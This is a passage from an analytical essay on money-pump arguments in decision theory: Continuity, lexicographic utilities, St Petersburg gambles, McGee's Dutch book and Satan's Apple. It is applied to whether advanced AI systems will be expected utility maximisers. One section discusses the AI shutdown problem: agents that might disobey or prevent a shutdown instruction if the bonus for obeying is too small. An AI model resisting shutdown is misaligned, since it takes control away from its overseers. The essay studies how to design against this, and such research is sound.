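Gustafsson gives a counterexample, called Stochastic Leximin, to the idea that a cleverer pump could turn the near-certain loss into a certain one. An agent with these preferences finds the worst outcome whose probability differs between two prospects and prefers the prospect less likely to produce it. (The printed definition has "greater" where it must mean "smaller", since otherwise the rule would rank certain death above a candy bar.) The rule is so cautious that it ranks $2 for certain above a gamble that pays $1 million with probability 0.999999 and $1 otherwise.

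If the agent's ranking of final outcomes is complete and transitive, Stochastic Leximin satisfies the other three axioms. Any two finite prospects either match exactly or have a worst outcome on which their probabilities differ, so its ranking of prospects is complete. That ranking is transitive for the same reason that dictionary order is. It also satisfies Independence, because mixing both prospects with the same third prospect shrinks the differences in probability but doesn't change which outcome is the worst one on which they differ.

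No money pump can lead this agent to a sure loss. Gustafsson cites an unpublished manuscript by Kacper Kowalczyk for this result. The rough reason is that taking a penny off every outcome makes the worst outcome worse, so the agent always ranks the free version of a prospect above the version it has to pay for. The agent also satisfies Independence, so it never needs to pay for protection against its own later choices.

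The first premise of the argument about AI is that an agent that breaks any of the four axioms is exploitable. Stochastic Leximin shows that this premise is false for Continuity, which is a more serious problem for the argument than a missing proof would be.

A theorem that Melvin Hausner published in 1954 describes the preferences of an agent that satisfies Completeness, Transitivity and Independence, without assuming Continuity. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) explains that such an agent still compares prospects by expected utility, but each outcome may need a list of utilities instead of a single number. The agent compares the expected values of the first entries, and compares those of the second entries only if the first are equal. Continuity reduces the list to one number.

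For the candy-bar lover, death could have a utility of (−1, 0), one bar (0, 1) and two bars (0, 2). Accepting a one-in-a-trillion risk of death to get the second bar then has an expected first entry just below zero, so the candy-bar lover prefers a guaranteed single bar, and the extra candy makes no difference. Even if the finite pumps against violating the other three axioms all succeed, they support only a form of expected utility theory in which utilities can be lists like these.

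### Fanaticism and timidity

One can defend the immortality seeker by saying that immortality is infinitely better than an ordinary life, so a small chance of it is worth a small payment. Gustafsson replies that such a person should then pay any finite amount for any increase in the chance, however small, which seems fanatical. But he adds that an infinite difference in value may justify such behaviour, and he regards his argument as compelling only for agents whose preferences include no rationally permitted infinite differences.

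That concession weakens the argument considerably. By Hausner's theorem, an agent that satisfies the other three axioms but violates Continuity has some preferences that outweigh others by more than any finite factor. The argument is therefore most persuasive to people who already think such differences are irrational.

The candy-bar lover has the opposite fault. In *Summary*, an account of a paper by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, Francis calls it "unreasonably timid" to sit at home because a car might kill you on the walk to the shops. The candy-bar lover would stay at home if that really were safer, whatever they were missing. Both kinds of agent let tiny differences in probability decide nearly everything, because two real options almost never have exactly the same chance of death or immortality.

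### Would AI systems avoid this?

Bales considers repairing the argument about AI by claiming that advanced systems will avoid quasi-exploitation as well as guaranteed losses, but he sees no reason to accept this claim without further argument. A system designed to promote wellbeing might assign disvalue to suffering in proportion to the number of people who suffer. It might then assign infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people, and accept a fixed loss to avoid any chance of it. This design doesn't seem to contain a mistake that its developers would be sure to correct.

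He also doubts that quasi-exploitability makes the system easy for an adversary to exploit. A swindler might promise infinite value in return for £100. But the system has to consider whether another use of the £100 would better promote infinite value, and one probably would, especially as the swindler may be lying.

I think that is right about the swindler, but the £100 still goes to whichever project has the best chance of producing infinite value, and none of it goes to finite goods. The system's competence could suffer badly even if no one exploits it, and its developers would then have a reason to change it that is unrelated to money pumps.

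Bales suggests two other repairs. The first is to drop Continuity and predict only that AI will satisfy the other three axioms, although that prediction may constrain AI behaviour too little to be useful. The second is to keep Continuity as a simplifying assumption, without claiming that arguments from exploitation support it.

Many AI systems may satisfy Continuity simply because reinforcement learning uses a numerical reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) lists Continuity among the axioms that allow a single number to represent a goal. An agent that maximised its expected total reward, with finite values, would satisfy Continuity because of how its designers wrote down the goal.

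### Building agents that break Continuity on purpose

Shakerinava and colleagues want designers to write down goals using an axiom called Safety First, under which any chance of a critically unsafe outcome makes a prospect worse than every safe one. This is the candy-bar lover's preference, with the unsafe outcome in place of death. The agent needs two numbers, the probability of staying safe and the expected reward. In their example, an agent has four steps to move around a small map on which some moves carry a 10% risk. It gives up a high reward to take a safer route from one starting point, but goes for the reward from another, where both routes are equally safe.

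Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, make a similar proposal for the shutdown problem. This is the problem of designing an agent that shuts down when told to, neither prevents nor causes the instruction, and otherwise does its job well. (Utilities are Archimedean if enough copies of a small gain eventually outweigh any large one.)

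One approach is to give the agent a finite bonus for obeying, which means shutting down if the human wants that and staying on if the human doesn't. The bonus has to be larger than anything the agent could gain by disobeying. Suppose each task is worth up to 10 units. A bonus of 25 is enough if disobeying lets the agent finish two more tasks, but not if it lets the agent finish three. Since the number of tasks can be arbitrarily large, no finite bonus is enough for all cases. An infinite bonus fails too, because infinity plus 5 is no larger than infinity plus 3, so the agent couldn't tell a good way of doing its task from a bad one. A list of two utilities, with obedience first and the task second, avoids both problems.

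Benavoli and colleagues recognise that absolute priorities can go wrong. Driving always carries some chance of killing someone, so a robot that put "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive to get coffee. They think shutdown is more manageable because the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare for its consequences, for instance by keeping a qualified pilot ready when an autopilot switches off. They leave how to implement such utilities to future work.

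In their model, each act either obeys the instruction or doesn't. A real robot might miss the instruction because of a flat battery or a bad connection, so it would have only some probability of obeying. If it ranked prospects first by that probability, it would put off the coffee and keep checking its battery and connection for as long as this raised the probability at all. With a finite bonus of 10 million units for obeying and a coffee worth 10, it would stop checking once the remaining improvement in that probability fell below one in a million.

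## A few trades involving a St Petersburg gamble

An expected utility maximiser with unbounded utility is safe from every finite pump, but someone who can offer it a gamble with infinitely many possible payoffs can exploit it. They need only two choices to make it pay for something it could have kept for free.

The usual example is the St Petersburg gamble, which the mathematician Nicolas Bernoulli described in a letter in 1713. It is named after the city whose academy published his cousin Daniel's analysis of it in 1738. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The player gets $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 if it happens on the second, $8 on the third and so on, so the chance of winning 2^n dollars is 1/2^n. Every possible payoff is finite, but the expected payoff is infinite, because each of the infinitely many possible payoffs adds 2^n × 1/2^n = $1 to it.

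### Two trades with Lin

*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) describes a fictional woman, Lin, who values money linearly, so each extra dollar is worth the same to her however rich she already is. She ranks finite gambles by their expected payoff. She also respects dominance. If one prospect is sure to turn out at least as well as another and might turn out better, she prefers it, even when there are infinitely many possible outcomes.

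Lin owns a ticket for a St Petersburg gamble. Suppose a second ticket pays the same amounts but becomes worthless if the first n tosses all land tails. This limited ticket is worth $n to her, because it has n possible prizes and each adds a dollar. Her own ticket never pays less and sometimes pays more, so it's worth more than $n. This is true for every n, so she wouldn't sell her ticket for any finite sum.

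Now a stranger in Long Beach offers to swap tickets with her and add $100 in cash. The stranger's ticket, B, is for an identical game played with a different coin from Lin's ticket, A. The ride there and back costs $50, so Lin's options are:

- Stay at home and keep A.
- Take the ride, find out what B pays, and then choose:
  - keep A, which leaves her with A less $50, or
  - swap, which leaves her with B plus $50.

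Lin is indifferent between the two tickets, so she prefers B plus $50 to A and sets off. On the stranger's porch, she sees on her phone that coin B first landed heads on the fourth toss, which makes B worth $16. Swapping would now get her $116, but A is worth more to her than any finite sum, so she goes home with A, $50 poorer than if she had never left.

The ticket would have paid a finite sum however coin B had landed, and Lin would have refused to swap, so the $16 was not bad luck. If she had used backward induction, she would have foreseen this and stayed at home.

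Russell and Isaacs therefore give a second version, in which foresight is what costs her the money. This time the stranger is coming to visit Lin. They will tell her what her own ticket pays, and then offer to swap it for B if she gives them $100. She can pay $50 to call off the visit:

- Pay $50 to avoid the meeting, which leaves her with A less $50.
- Meet the stranger, find out what A pays, and then choose:
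  - keep A, at no cost, or
  - swap, which leaves her with B less $100.

Suppose Lin learns that A pays $1,024. She would swap, because an unplayed ticket is worth more to her than any finite sum, even after she subtracts $100. She would do the same if A paid a billion dollars, so she can predict that meeting the stranger means ending up with B less $100. Before she knows what A pays, she thinks this is worse than A less $50. So she pays the $50 and is certain to be $50 worse off than if she had met the stranger and kept her ticket.

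This pump has the same form as the one for Independence, in which an agent pays $100 before a coin toss to avoid a choice it would otherwise make after the toss. Lin makes at most two choices and has three possible plans. The pump involves infinity only because the coin tosses have infinitely many possible results.

### The Countable Sure Thing Principle

Russell and Isaacs trace Lin's trouble to a mismatch between her current preferences and those she knows she will have once she has learned something. She breaks a rule they call the Countable Sure Thing Principle, which applies to any finite or infinite list of events where each has a positive probability and exactly one will happen. If an agent would rank B at least as high as A given each event on the list, it must rank B at least as high as A now. If it would also strictly prefer B given at least one of the events, it must strictly prefer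 B now. For finite lists, this is the statistician Leonard Savage's Sure Thing Principle, a close relative of Independence.

Lin violates the infinite version of the principle. Ticket A's first heads could come on the first toss, the second, and so on. Given any of these results, she prefers the unplayed B, so the principle requires her to prefer B now. The same reasoning about B's possible results requires her to prefer A. She can't strictly prefer each ticket to the other, so no agent that values the gamble above every one of its possible payoffs can obey the principle.

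One could restrict the principle so that it doesn't apply to gambles that are better than every one of their possible results. This removes the contradiction, but Lin still pays the $50.

Russell and Isaacs argue that anyone who accepts Savage's principle because of money pumps should also accept the infinite version. Both Lin and an agent that breaks Savage's principle can be led, after learning something new, into a plan that was sure to turn out worse than another. Both will sometimes pay to avoid free information, and both reject advice from people who know more. Suppose a friend with Lin's preferences learns what A pays and may tell her only what to do. Whatever A pays, the friend will advise her to pay $100 and swap. Lin will know this beforehand and still think swapping is a bad idea. The two cases differ only in how many possible answers there are to the question "What does the ticket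 pay?"

Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne hold in a paper that a rational agent may choose a dominated plan in infinite cases. Russell and Isaacs find two arguments for this in that paper. The first is that when there are infinitely many plans, each may be worse than some other, so the agent can't be blamed for picking a dominated one. This happens in a series of bets designed by Vann McGee. The argument doesn't apply to Lin, who has only three plans and could have chosen one that nothing dominates.

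The second argument, that Lin chooses well at each moment and merely lacks control over her later self, applies equally to an agent that pays $100 before a single coin toss. It is close to Johanna Thoma's objection to the finite pumps, and anyone persuaded by it should doubt those pumps too. Anyone who appeals to resolute choice should also doubt them. Lin could decide to meet the stranger and keep her ticket whatever she learned, but Russell and Isaacs regard this as giving up on decision theory for every choice but the first.

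Russell and Isaacs acknowledge that some other arguments for Savage's principle, such as those about long-run outcomes, don't extend so easily to infinite cases. Someone who accepts the finite principle for those reasons can consistently reject the infinite one.

### Giving the gamble an infinite value

A different response is that Lin needs a better arithmetic for infinite values. If the only infinite value is ∞, a ticket has the same value as a 50% chance of a ticket, or as a ticket with every prize doubled. To avoid such results, many decision theorists have required utility to be bounded. In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) argues that this is premature, because it solves a technical problem by changing how people rank ordinary finite options. Under a bounded utility function, for instance, an extra happy life can't always add the same value regardless of how many others there are.

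Ord instead uses the hyperreal numbers, which extend the real numbers with many different infinite ones. One of these, ω, corresponds to the endless sequence 1, 2, 3, .... Ord values the St Petersburg gamble by adding up what each possible payoff contributes to the expectation, in order of payoff size. The total for all payoffs up to n is the base-2 logarithm of n, rounded down. The gamble's value is therefore the base-2 logarithm of ω, rounded down, which is infinite but much smaller than ω. A 50% chance of the gamble is worth half as much.

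The answer depends on the order of the terms. Adding them toss by toss instead gives 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is ω. Ord recognises this and fixes the order by size of payoff.

These values would help Lin compare tickets, but she would still pay the $50. Under Ord's method, A less $50 is worth more than B less $100, and B less $100 is worth more than any finite result she could learn about. So she would still swap after the meeting and still pay to avoid it. Ord can answer the argument that utility should be bounded because infinite expectations seem impossible to compare, but not the argument from Lin's two choices.

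Russell and Isaacs make a related point that applies to any system of infinite numbers. Suppose a guaranteed outcome had exactly the same utility as the ticket. It would be better than every finite sum of money, because the ticket is. But the ticket is certain to pay a finite sum, so by dominance the guaranteed outcome would be better than the ticket, which contradicts the assumption that their utilities are equal. So no guaranteed outcome, even an invented one, could be exactly as good as the ticket.

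### Limitedness, a weaker condition than bounded utility

Bounded utility would protect Lin. Suppose she has no other money and the utility of x dollars is x/(x + 1,000,000). The ticket is then worth about $19.43 to her. If she learned that it paid $32 or more, she would be glad to keep it, so the ticket is no longer better than every possible result.

But Russell and Isaacs show that the Countable Sure Thing Principle requires a weaker condition, which they call Limitedness. They define "at least twice as good" without assuming a utility function. Relative to staying at home, a trip to the aquarium is at least twice as good as a trip to the park if a coin toss between the aquarium and home is at least as good as a certain trip to the park. An agent's preferences are Limited if there's no endless sequence of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the one before, relative to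 the same baseline. With such a sequence, one could build a gamble that, like the St Petersburg gamble, is better than anything it could lead to.

Their example of Limited preferences without bounded utility is Maggie, for whom the aquarium is infinitely better than the park. She picks whichever prospect has the higher chance of the aquarium and considers the park only to break ties. Like the candy-bar lover, she violates Continuity, so she has no ordinary utility function, bounded or unbounded. Still, any sequence of doublings has to end. If she starts with a 1% chance of the park, she can double it six times before it would pass 100%. She could then switch to a one-in-a-million chance of the aquarium, which she prefers to any chance of the park, and double that 19 times before it too would pass 100%.

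The candy-bar lover's preferences over death, one bar and two bars are Limited for the same reason. So even if the argument from Lin's trades succeeds, it doesn't support Continuity.

Russell and Isaacs prove that, for an agent with complete and transitive preferences, the infinite principle (in its version for probability distributions) is equivalent to ordinary Independence and Limitedness. It is also equivalent to ranking prospects by lists of expected utilities, as in Hausner's theorem, with every entry bounded. The lists may be infinitely long, so there can be endlessly many levels of value, each infinitely less important than the last, but there can't be an endless series of levels that increase in importance this way. If the agent also satisfies Continuity, it has an ordinary bounded utility function.

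That conclusion has a drawback, and Russell and Isaacs say they are not sure what to think. McGee pointed out that someone with bounded utility must at some point prefer a Snickers bar today to a thousand years of happiness in the far future. Suppose, for example, that the utility of living x years is x/(x + 1,000). The first thousand years are then worth about 500,000 times as much as the thousand years that follow the millionth. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne imagine a Methuselah who would give up a guaranteed dollar for any chance, however small, of extending his life, if the extension were long enough. His preferences seem reasonable to Russell and Isaacs, but someone could exploit him with a St Petersburg gamble in years of life, as the stranger exploits Lin.

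They are also unpersuaded by the opposite intuition, that it's absurd to give up a lot for a tiny chance of something enormous. They point to an experiment in which people would pay no more to save 20,000 birds than other people would pay to save 2,000. Human intuition about large numbers may be too poor to settle the question.

### Cutting the gamble off

If the game stops after N tosses and pays nothing when they all land tails, the ticket is worth exactly $N.

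Lin again has the choice between paying $50 to avoid the stranger and meeting them. After the meeting, she can swap for a fresh ticket worth $200 by paying $100, which leaves her with $100 of expected value. She should do so if her own ticket turns out to pay $64 or less, and keep it if it pays $128 or more. Her ticket pays $64 or less with probability 63/64, ignoring the negligible chance of 200 tails in a row. The prizes from $128 upwards make up 194 of the 200 possible prizes, and each adds a dollar. So the meeting is worth

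63/64 × 100 + 194 ≈ $292.

She would have $200 if she never learned anything, and $150 if she paid to stay ignorant. She should be willing to pay up to $92 for the meeting, rather than pay to avoid it.

The same calculation gives these results for other limits:

| Most tosses allowed | Value of the ticket | Value if she pays $50 to avoid the meeting | Value if she meets the stranger | Chance that she keeps her ticket |
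|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | $40 | −$10 | $40 | Certain |
| 150 | $150 | $100 | $193 | 1 in 32 |
| 200 | $200 | $150 | $292 | 1 in 64 |
| 1,000 | $1,000 | $950 | $1,889 | 1 in 512 |
| 1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $999,950 | $1,999,879 | 1 in 524,288 |

The meeting becomes more attractive as the limit rises, but with no limit, Lin pays to avoid it. In the pumps for Continuity, a smaller risk brings the exploiter closer to a sure profit, whereas here, raising the limit takes Lin further from the loss.

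The last column shows the reason for the jump. With a limit of a million tosses, Lin almost always swaps, but the rare cases where she keeps her ticket contribute about half the value of the meeting. Raising the limit makes these cases rarer and their prizes larger, so they still contribute about half. With no limit, she never keeps the ticket, so that half of the value disappears.

The ride to Long Beach also stops being a mistake. With a limit of 200 tosses, Lin takes the ride and swaps if B turns out to pay at least $128, which happens about once in 64 times. Otherwise she comes home with her own ticket and $50 less. On average she ends up with about $342 if she goes, compared with $200 if she stays at home.

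None of this depends on the particular fees. Suppose an agent can learn one of finitely many results r, with probabilities p(r), before choosing among finitely many options, and every option has a finite expected utility. Let a* be the option it would choose without the information. After learning r, it can pick the best option given r, which is at least as good as a* given r. So

Σ p(r) × (the best expected utility available given r) ≥ Σ p(r) × EU(a* given r) = EU(a*).

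The left side is what the agent can expect if it learns the result first, and the right side is what it can expect if it doesn't. Free information therefore never has a negative expected value, provided the agent can understand it and can ignore it. The statistician I. J. Good published this theorem in 1966. It holds for any finite number of tosses. With no limit on the tosses, both sides are infinite for Lin, and the inequality no longer determines whether she prefers to learn the result first.

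Limiting what Lin can learn also protects her. Suppose the game has no limit, but the stranger's device shows exact payoffs only up to 2^40 dollars and shows "more than 2^40" for anything higher. If it shows an exact payoff, she swaps. If it shows "more than 2^40", her ticket still has infinitely many possible payoffs and is at least as good as a fresh ticket with every prize multiplied by 2^40, so she keeps it. There are only 41 possible messages, so if Lin obeys Savage's finite principle, acting on the message is at least as good for her as ignoring it, and she has no reason to pay $50.

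The pump requires both an infinite gamble and a message that could report any of its infinitely many results. Russell and Isaacs think that questions with infinitely many answers are entirely normal, and give the example of looking out of a window to see what's there. This is less clear for a machine, because a camera with 12 million pixels and 24 bits per pixel can produce only finitely many different images, at most 2^288,000,000.

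### What the seller can afford

The seller of the ticket must also be able to pay the prizes. A seller with 2^40 dollars, about $1.1 trillion, can cover a game of at most 40 tosses, so their ticket is worth about $40. Promising the whole fortune if the first 40 tosses all land tails adds only one dollar to its value.

The seller must double their fortune to add one dollar to the ticket's value. They would need about 1.6 × 10^60 dollars to back the $200 ticket, and with 10^100 dollars they could back a ticket worth about $332. If Lin knows the seller's budget, she can value money linearly and still refuse to pay much for a ticket.

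But she has to be certain there is some limit. If she thinks there's a one-in-a-billion chance that the seller can pay any sum, the expected payoff is again infinite, because a billionth of an infinite expectation is still infinite. Lin's utility also depends on money, which someone has to pay her. An agent that cared about something else might face a gamble like this without a seller, because of its own uncertainty about the future.

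### Christiano's impossibility result

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has shown that the trouble doesn't depend on trades, fees or even the existence of a utility function. He assumes three things:

- The agent never prefers X to Y and also Y to X.
- Its preferences are unbounded, in the sense that there is a baseline and an endless sequence of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the last relative to that baseline.
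- If it replaces every part of a lottery with something better, the whole lottery gets better, even when there are infinitely many parts.

No preferences can satisfy all three. To see why, take an agent like Lin and the prizes $1, $3, $9, $27 and so on, each three times the last. Now consider two lotteries that each begin by drawing one of infinitely many rows:

| Chance of drawing this row | First lottery pays | Second lottery pays | Expected payoff of the second, given this row |
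|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Nothing | $1 or nothing, on a coin toss | $0.50 |
| 1/4 | $1 | $3 or nothing, on a coin toss | $1.50 |
| 1/8 | $3 | $9 or nothing, on a coin toss | $4.50 |
| 1/16 | $9 | $27 or nothing, on a coin toss | $13.50 |
| … | … | … | … |

The second lottery is better in every row, so the third assumption requires the agent to prefer it. But both lotteries give a 1/2 chance of nothing, a 1/4 chance of $1, a 1/8 chance of $3, a 1/16 chance of $9 and so on. As probability distributions over prizes, they are the same prospect, so the agent would have to prefer that prospect to itself.

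This argument also fails if the table has a finite number of rows. If it stops after four, the second lottery has a 1/32 chance of paying $27, while the first never pays more than $9. The second lottery is then better, so preferring it is not contradictory.

Christiano thinks the position is worse for an agent that cares without limit about both good and bad outcomes. Suppose a lottery gives a 1/2 chance of winning $1, a 1/4 chance of losing $3, a 1/8 chance of winning $9, a 1/16 chance of losing $27 and so on. If we group each win with the loss that follows it, every group has a negative expected payoff. If we instead leave the first win by itself and group each loss with the next win, every group has a positive expected payoff. The lottery then seems both worse and better than nothing. To derive this contradiction, Christiano needs only the modest rule that a lottery made entirely of parts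 worse than X is itself worse than X, and the matching rule for parts better than X.

Christiano calls his argument extremely similar to one by Beckstead and Thomas, who describe the problems that unbounded payoffs cause for reckless agents. A reckless agent would give up any sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of something good enough. Christiano thinks the easiest solution is to drop unbounded preferences. For someone who won't, he suggests no longer using probability distributions to describe uncertainty, which he admits is drastic.

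### Is unbounded utility to blame?

Critics reply that the trouble comes from gambles without a finite expectation, and that an agent can have unbounded utility without ever facing one. Change the prizes in the St Petersburg game from 2^n dollars to 1.5^n dollars. There are still infinitely many possible payoffs and no largest one, but the expected payoff is

0.75 + 0.75² + 0.75³ + … = $3.

If Lin's ticket were for this game, she would be glad to learn that the coin first landed heads on the third toss, because the ticket would then pay about $3.38. Good's result applies to her again, even if she can learn any of the infinitely many results. Extreme outcomes cause no problem if they are unlikely enough, because an agent's expectations then stay finite when it combines finitely many gambles of this kind or learns that an event of positive probability has happened.

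Several writers have tried to build decision theories that allow unbounded utility. *Utility need not be bounded* replaces Savage's axioms with a set that allows it and treats gambles of infinite utility as "second-class citizens", much as mathematicians treat functions with an infinite integral. *Decision theory unbound* (2024) also argues that unbounded utility in ethics is compatible with an attractive decision theory. In *Symmetries of Value*, Goodsell (2025) looks for principles that could rank gambles whose expected utility is undefined. One candidate principle is that the ranking should not change when the same amount is added to every outcome, or when every outcome is multiplied by the same positive number.

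Infinite gambles are hard to set aside because one can build them from payments of finite value. A guaranteed payment of 2^n dollars has a finite value for every n, but mixing these payments with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on produces the St Petersburg gamble. The critics therefore have to allow mixtures of finitely many prospects while refusing some mixtures of infinitely many.

Christiano doubts that there is a principled way to draw this line. If an agent may face infinitely many decisions, each with finitely many possible outcomes, then its parents' decisions about how to raise it already had infinitely many possible outcomes. His own probability distribution over how many happy people there could be also seems to him to have no finite expectation. The critics can answer that such a distribution gives too much probability to enormous numbers, but they need a reason for thinking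 so other than avoiding the paradox.

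## Endless series of offers, with and without bounded utility

The stranger needs only two choices to exploit Lin, because each ticket has infinitely many possible payoffs. An exploiter can also use simpler gambles if there are infinitely many of them. In 1999 Vann McGee described an infinite series of bets, each with three possible results. Lin would gladly accept any one of them, but she loses a dollar if she accepts them all.

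### McGee's Dutch book

In *Trust in Bayes*, Yudkowsky discusses an endless series of bets on a fair coin that is tossed until it lands tails. Bet 1 loses $1 if the first tails comes on toss 1 and wins $3 if it comes on toss 2. Bet 2 loses $4 on toss 2 and wins $9 on toss 3. Bet 3 loses $10 on toss 3 and wins $21 on toss 4. In all other cases, no money changes hands. Each later bet's loss is twice the previous loss plus $2, and its win is twice the previous win plus $3.

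| First tails comes on | Chance | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Bet 4 | All the bets together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss 1 | 1/2 | −$1 | | | | −$1 |
| Toss 2 | 1/4 | +$3 | −$4 | | | −$1 |
| Toss 3 | 1/8 | | +$9 | −$10 | | −$1 |
| Toss 4 | 1/16 | | | +$21 | −$22 | −$1 |
| … | … | | | | … | −$1 |

Bet 1 is worth −$1 × 1/2 + $3 × 1/4 = $0.25 to Lin. Each later bet is worth half as much as the one before, so every bet has a positive expected payoff. Lin values money linearly, so the bets she has already accepted don't affect what the next one is worth to her, and she takes them all. But the win on each bet is $1 smaller than the loss on the next.

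She avoids a loss only if the coin never lands tails, which has probability zero. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2004) includes a variant in which the first bet also loses a dollar if the coin never lands tails. The agent then loses in every possible case, so the man offering the bets asks for his dollar without tossing the coin.

### Stopping after N bets

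Suppose Lin accepts the first N bets and the offers then stop. There are three possibilities:

- The first tails comes on one of the first N tosses. She loses $1. This has probability 1 − 1/2^N.
- The first tails comes on toss N + 1. She wins bet N, and there is no further bet to lose, so she gains 3·2^N − 3 dollars. This has probability 1/2^(N+1).
- The first tails comes later. She gains and loses nothing. This also has probability 1/2^(N+1).

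Her expected payoff in dollars is therefore

−(1 − 1/2^N) + (3·2^N − 3)/2^(N+1) = ½(1 − 1/2^N).

| Number of bets | Chance of losing $1 | Chance of winning | Size of the win | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 in 4 | $3 | $0.25 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 1 in 16 | $21 | $0.4375 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 1 in 2,048 | $3,069 | $0.4995 |
| 20 | 99.9999% | 1 in 2,097,152 | $3,145,725 | $0.4999995 |
| No limit | 100% | None | None | −$1 |

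The customer's loss is never certain after a finite number of bets. As in the pumps for Continuity, it gets closer and closer to certain, but here the customer's expected payoff also keeps rising. An exploiter who stops after 20 bets collects a dollar from almost everyone but still loses about 50 cents per customer on average, because about one customer in two million wins more than $3 million. After 40 bets, the exploiter would need about $3.3 trillion to cover the possible win.

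The gap between the finite and infinite cases can be larger than this. Lopez-Wild, in *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*, uses bets that lose £1 or win £3, lose £4 or win £12, lose £12 or win £32, and so on, with slightly different conditions. Each bet has an expected value of £1, so the first N are worth £N in expectation, but accepting the whole infinite series guarantees a loss of £1.

### Why bounded utility blocks these bets

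Suppose that Lin's utility is bounded and that she takes every bet McGee offers. After N bets, she is a dollar poorer with probability 1 − 1/2^N. The other outcomes have a combined probability of 1/2^N, and because her utility is bounded, their contribution to her expected utility shrinks to zero as N grows. Her expected utility therefore approaches the utility of being a dollar poorer, which is lower than the utility she started with. At least one of the bets must lower her expected utility, so she would turn that bet down.

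For example, suppose Lin has $1,000 and the utility of x dollars is x/(x + 1,000,000). She accepts the first eight bets but turns down the ninth, in which she would risk $766 to win $1,533. Each bet after that could cost her more than she owns.

McGee concludes that a rational agent's utility must be bounded. Yudkowsky replies that the argument treats the infinite case as if it were the limit of the finite ones. Accepting the first N bets is the right decision for every finite N, and its expected payoff approaches 50 cents as N grows. Accepting all of them loses $1. Since the payoff from accepting every bet isn't the limit of the finite payoffs, he sees no reason why the right decision should be the limit of the finite decisions.

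He compares the bets to an offer of as many dollars as the agent names. Naming 1 is worse than naming 2, naming 2 is worse than naming 3, and so on, so an agent that ruled out every number with a better alternative would never name a number. The sensible response is to pick a large number, even though a larger one is available.

In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Neel Krishnaswami objects that this gives up the main reason for choosing by expected value, which is that choices with a positive expected value should add up to a good result. Bounded utility guarantees a good result for McGee's bets, whereas Yudkowsky has to call an agent rational even though someone can make a Dutch book against it. Yudkowsky answers that a bound would give him the wrong values, because at some point it would make him prefer a 50% chance of a decillion units of fun to a 49.99% chance of unimaginably more.

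This dispute also assumes that the expected payoffs can be added up, and it isn't clear that they can. Yudkowsky adds up the odd-numbered bets one bet at a time and values them at a third of a dollar in total. But if the same bets are added up toss by toss, the running total keeps swinging between about $0.33 and −$1.17. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude, for their version, that the odd-numbered bets have no expected value and that nothing determines how they compare with other sets of bets.

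They also deny that unbounded utility is the cause of the problem. One could divide each of McGee's bets into small ones that risk $1 to win more than $2, and offer each small bet to a different person. Every bet would be favourable even to someone with bounded utility, and the person offering them would still make a sure profit. A similar result is possible without randomness. If infinitely many friends stand in a line numbered from 0, and each friend n hands n dollars to friend n − 1, everyone ends up a dollar richer. These examples show that infinite groups can produce money without an outside source, but no individual in them accepts a losing package. McGee's bets still can't exploit a single agent with bounded utility.

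### Series that work despite bounded utility

Other endless series work just as well against bounded utility, including one from Yudkowsky that involves no chance. Someone offers an agent 50 cents today or 75 cents tomorrow. Tomorrow they offer to replace the 75 cents with 87.5 cents the day after, and so on. After k trades the agent has a claim to 1 − 1/2^(k+1) dollars. This never reaches a dollar, so a utility function that levels off at a dollar gives the agent no reason to stop. But an agent that accepts every trade never gets any money.

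A bound on utility works against McGee's bets because it limits how much very unlikely outcomes can contribute to expected utility. Yudkowsky's trades involve no unlikely outcomes, so this defense doesn't apply to them. In his trades, a finite plan has a better result the longer it continues, but the endless plan has a bad result.

The best-known series of this kind is Satan's Apple, which Arntzenius and colleagues introduced. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) gives a version with explicit utilities. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, which would give Eve utilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. He offers her the first piece in a minute, the second 30 seconds later, the third 15 seconds after that, and so on, so he has offered them all after two minutes. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she has to leave the Garden of Eden, which lowers her utility by 10. If she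 takes only the first N, she stays and gets 1 − 1/2^N. If she takes them all, she gets 1 − 10 = −9.

Eve does better by taking any given piece, whatever she does with the others. If she takes only finitely many of the others, one more won't get her expelled, and she will have more apple. If she takes infinitely many, she will be expelled anyway, so she might as well have the extra apple. This holds for every piece, so she takes them all and ends up nine units worse off than if she had taken none.

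Gustafsson discusses a series with money instead of apples, which he calls the Infinite Money Pump. An exploiter offers an agent a dollar, then a second, then a third, and so on without end. The agent can refuse any offer and leave with the money it has. If it never refuses, it must give all the money back and pay an extra dollar. The exploiter only needs the agent to always prefer more money to less, which an agent with bounded utility can do.

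Another puzzle that Arntzenius and colleagues discuss has no penalty for never stopping, which might seem arbitrary in the last two cases. At 12:00 a bank gives a man ten roubles with serial numbers 1 to 10, on condition that he burns the lowest-numbered rouble he has. It repeats the offer with the next ten roubles at 12:30, then at 12:45, and so on, halving the interval each time. Each offer gains him nine roubles, so after N offers he has 9N. But at 1:00 he has none, because he has burned every rouble at some time before then.

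### Series that end at an unknown point

If an exploiter stops any of these series after N offers, the agent does best by accepting every offer, even if it doesn't know N in advance. Eve stays in the Garden with nearly the whole apple, and the man with the roubles has 9N of them.

Suppose that before each of Yudkowsky's trades there is a probability q that the offers stop, and that the agent then keeps what it has. It makes exactly k trades with probability q(1 − q)^k, so a policy of accepting everything is worth

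Σ q(1 − q)^k × (1 − 1/2^(k+1)) = 1/(1 + q) dollars,

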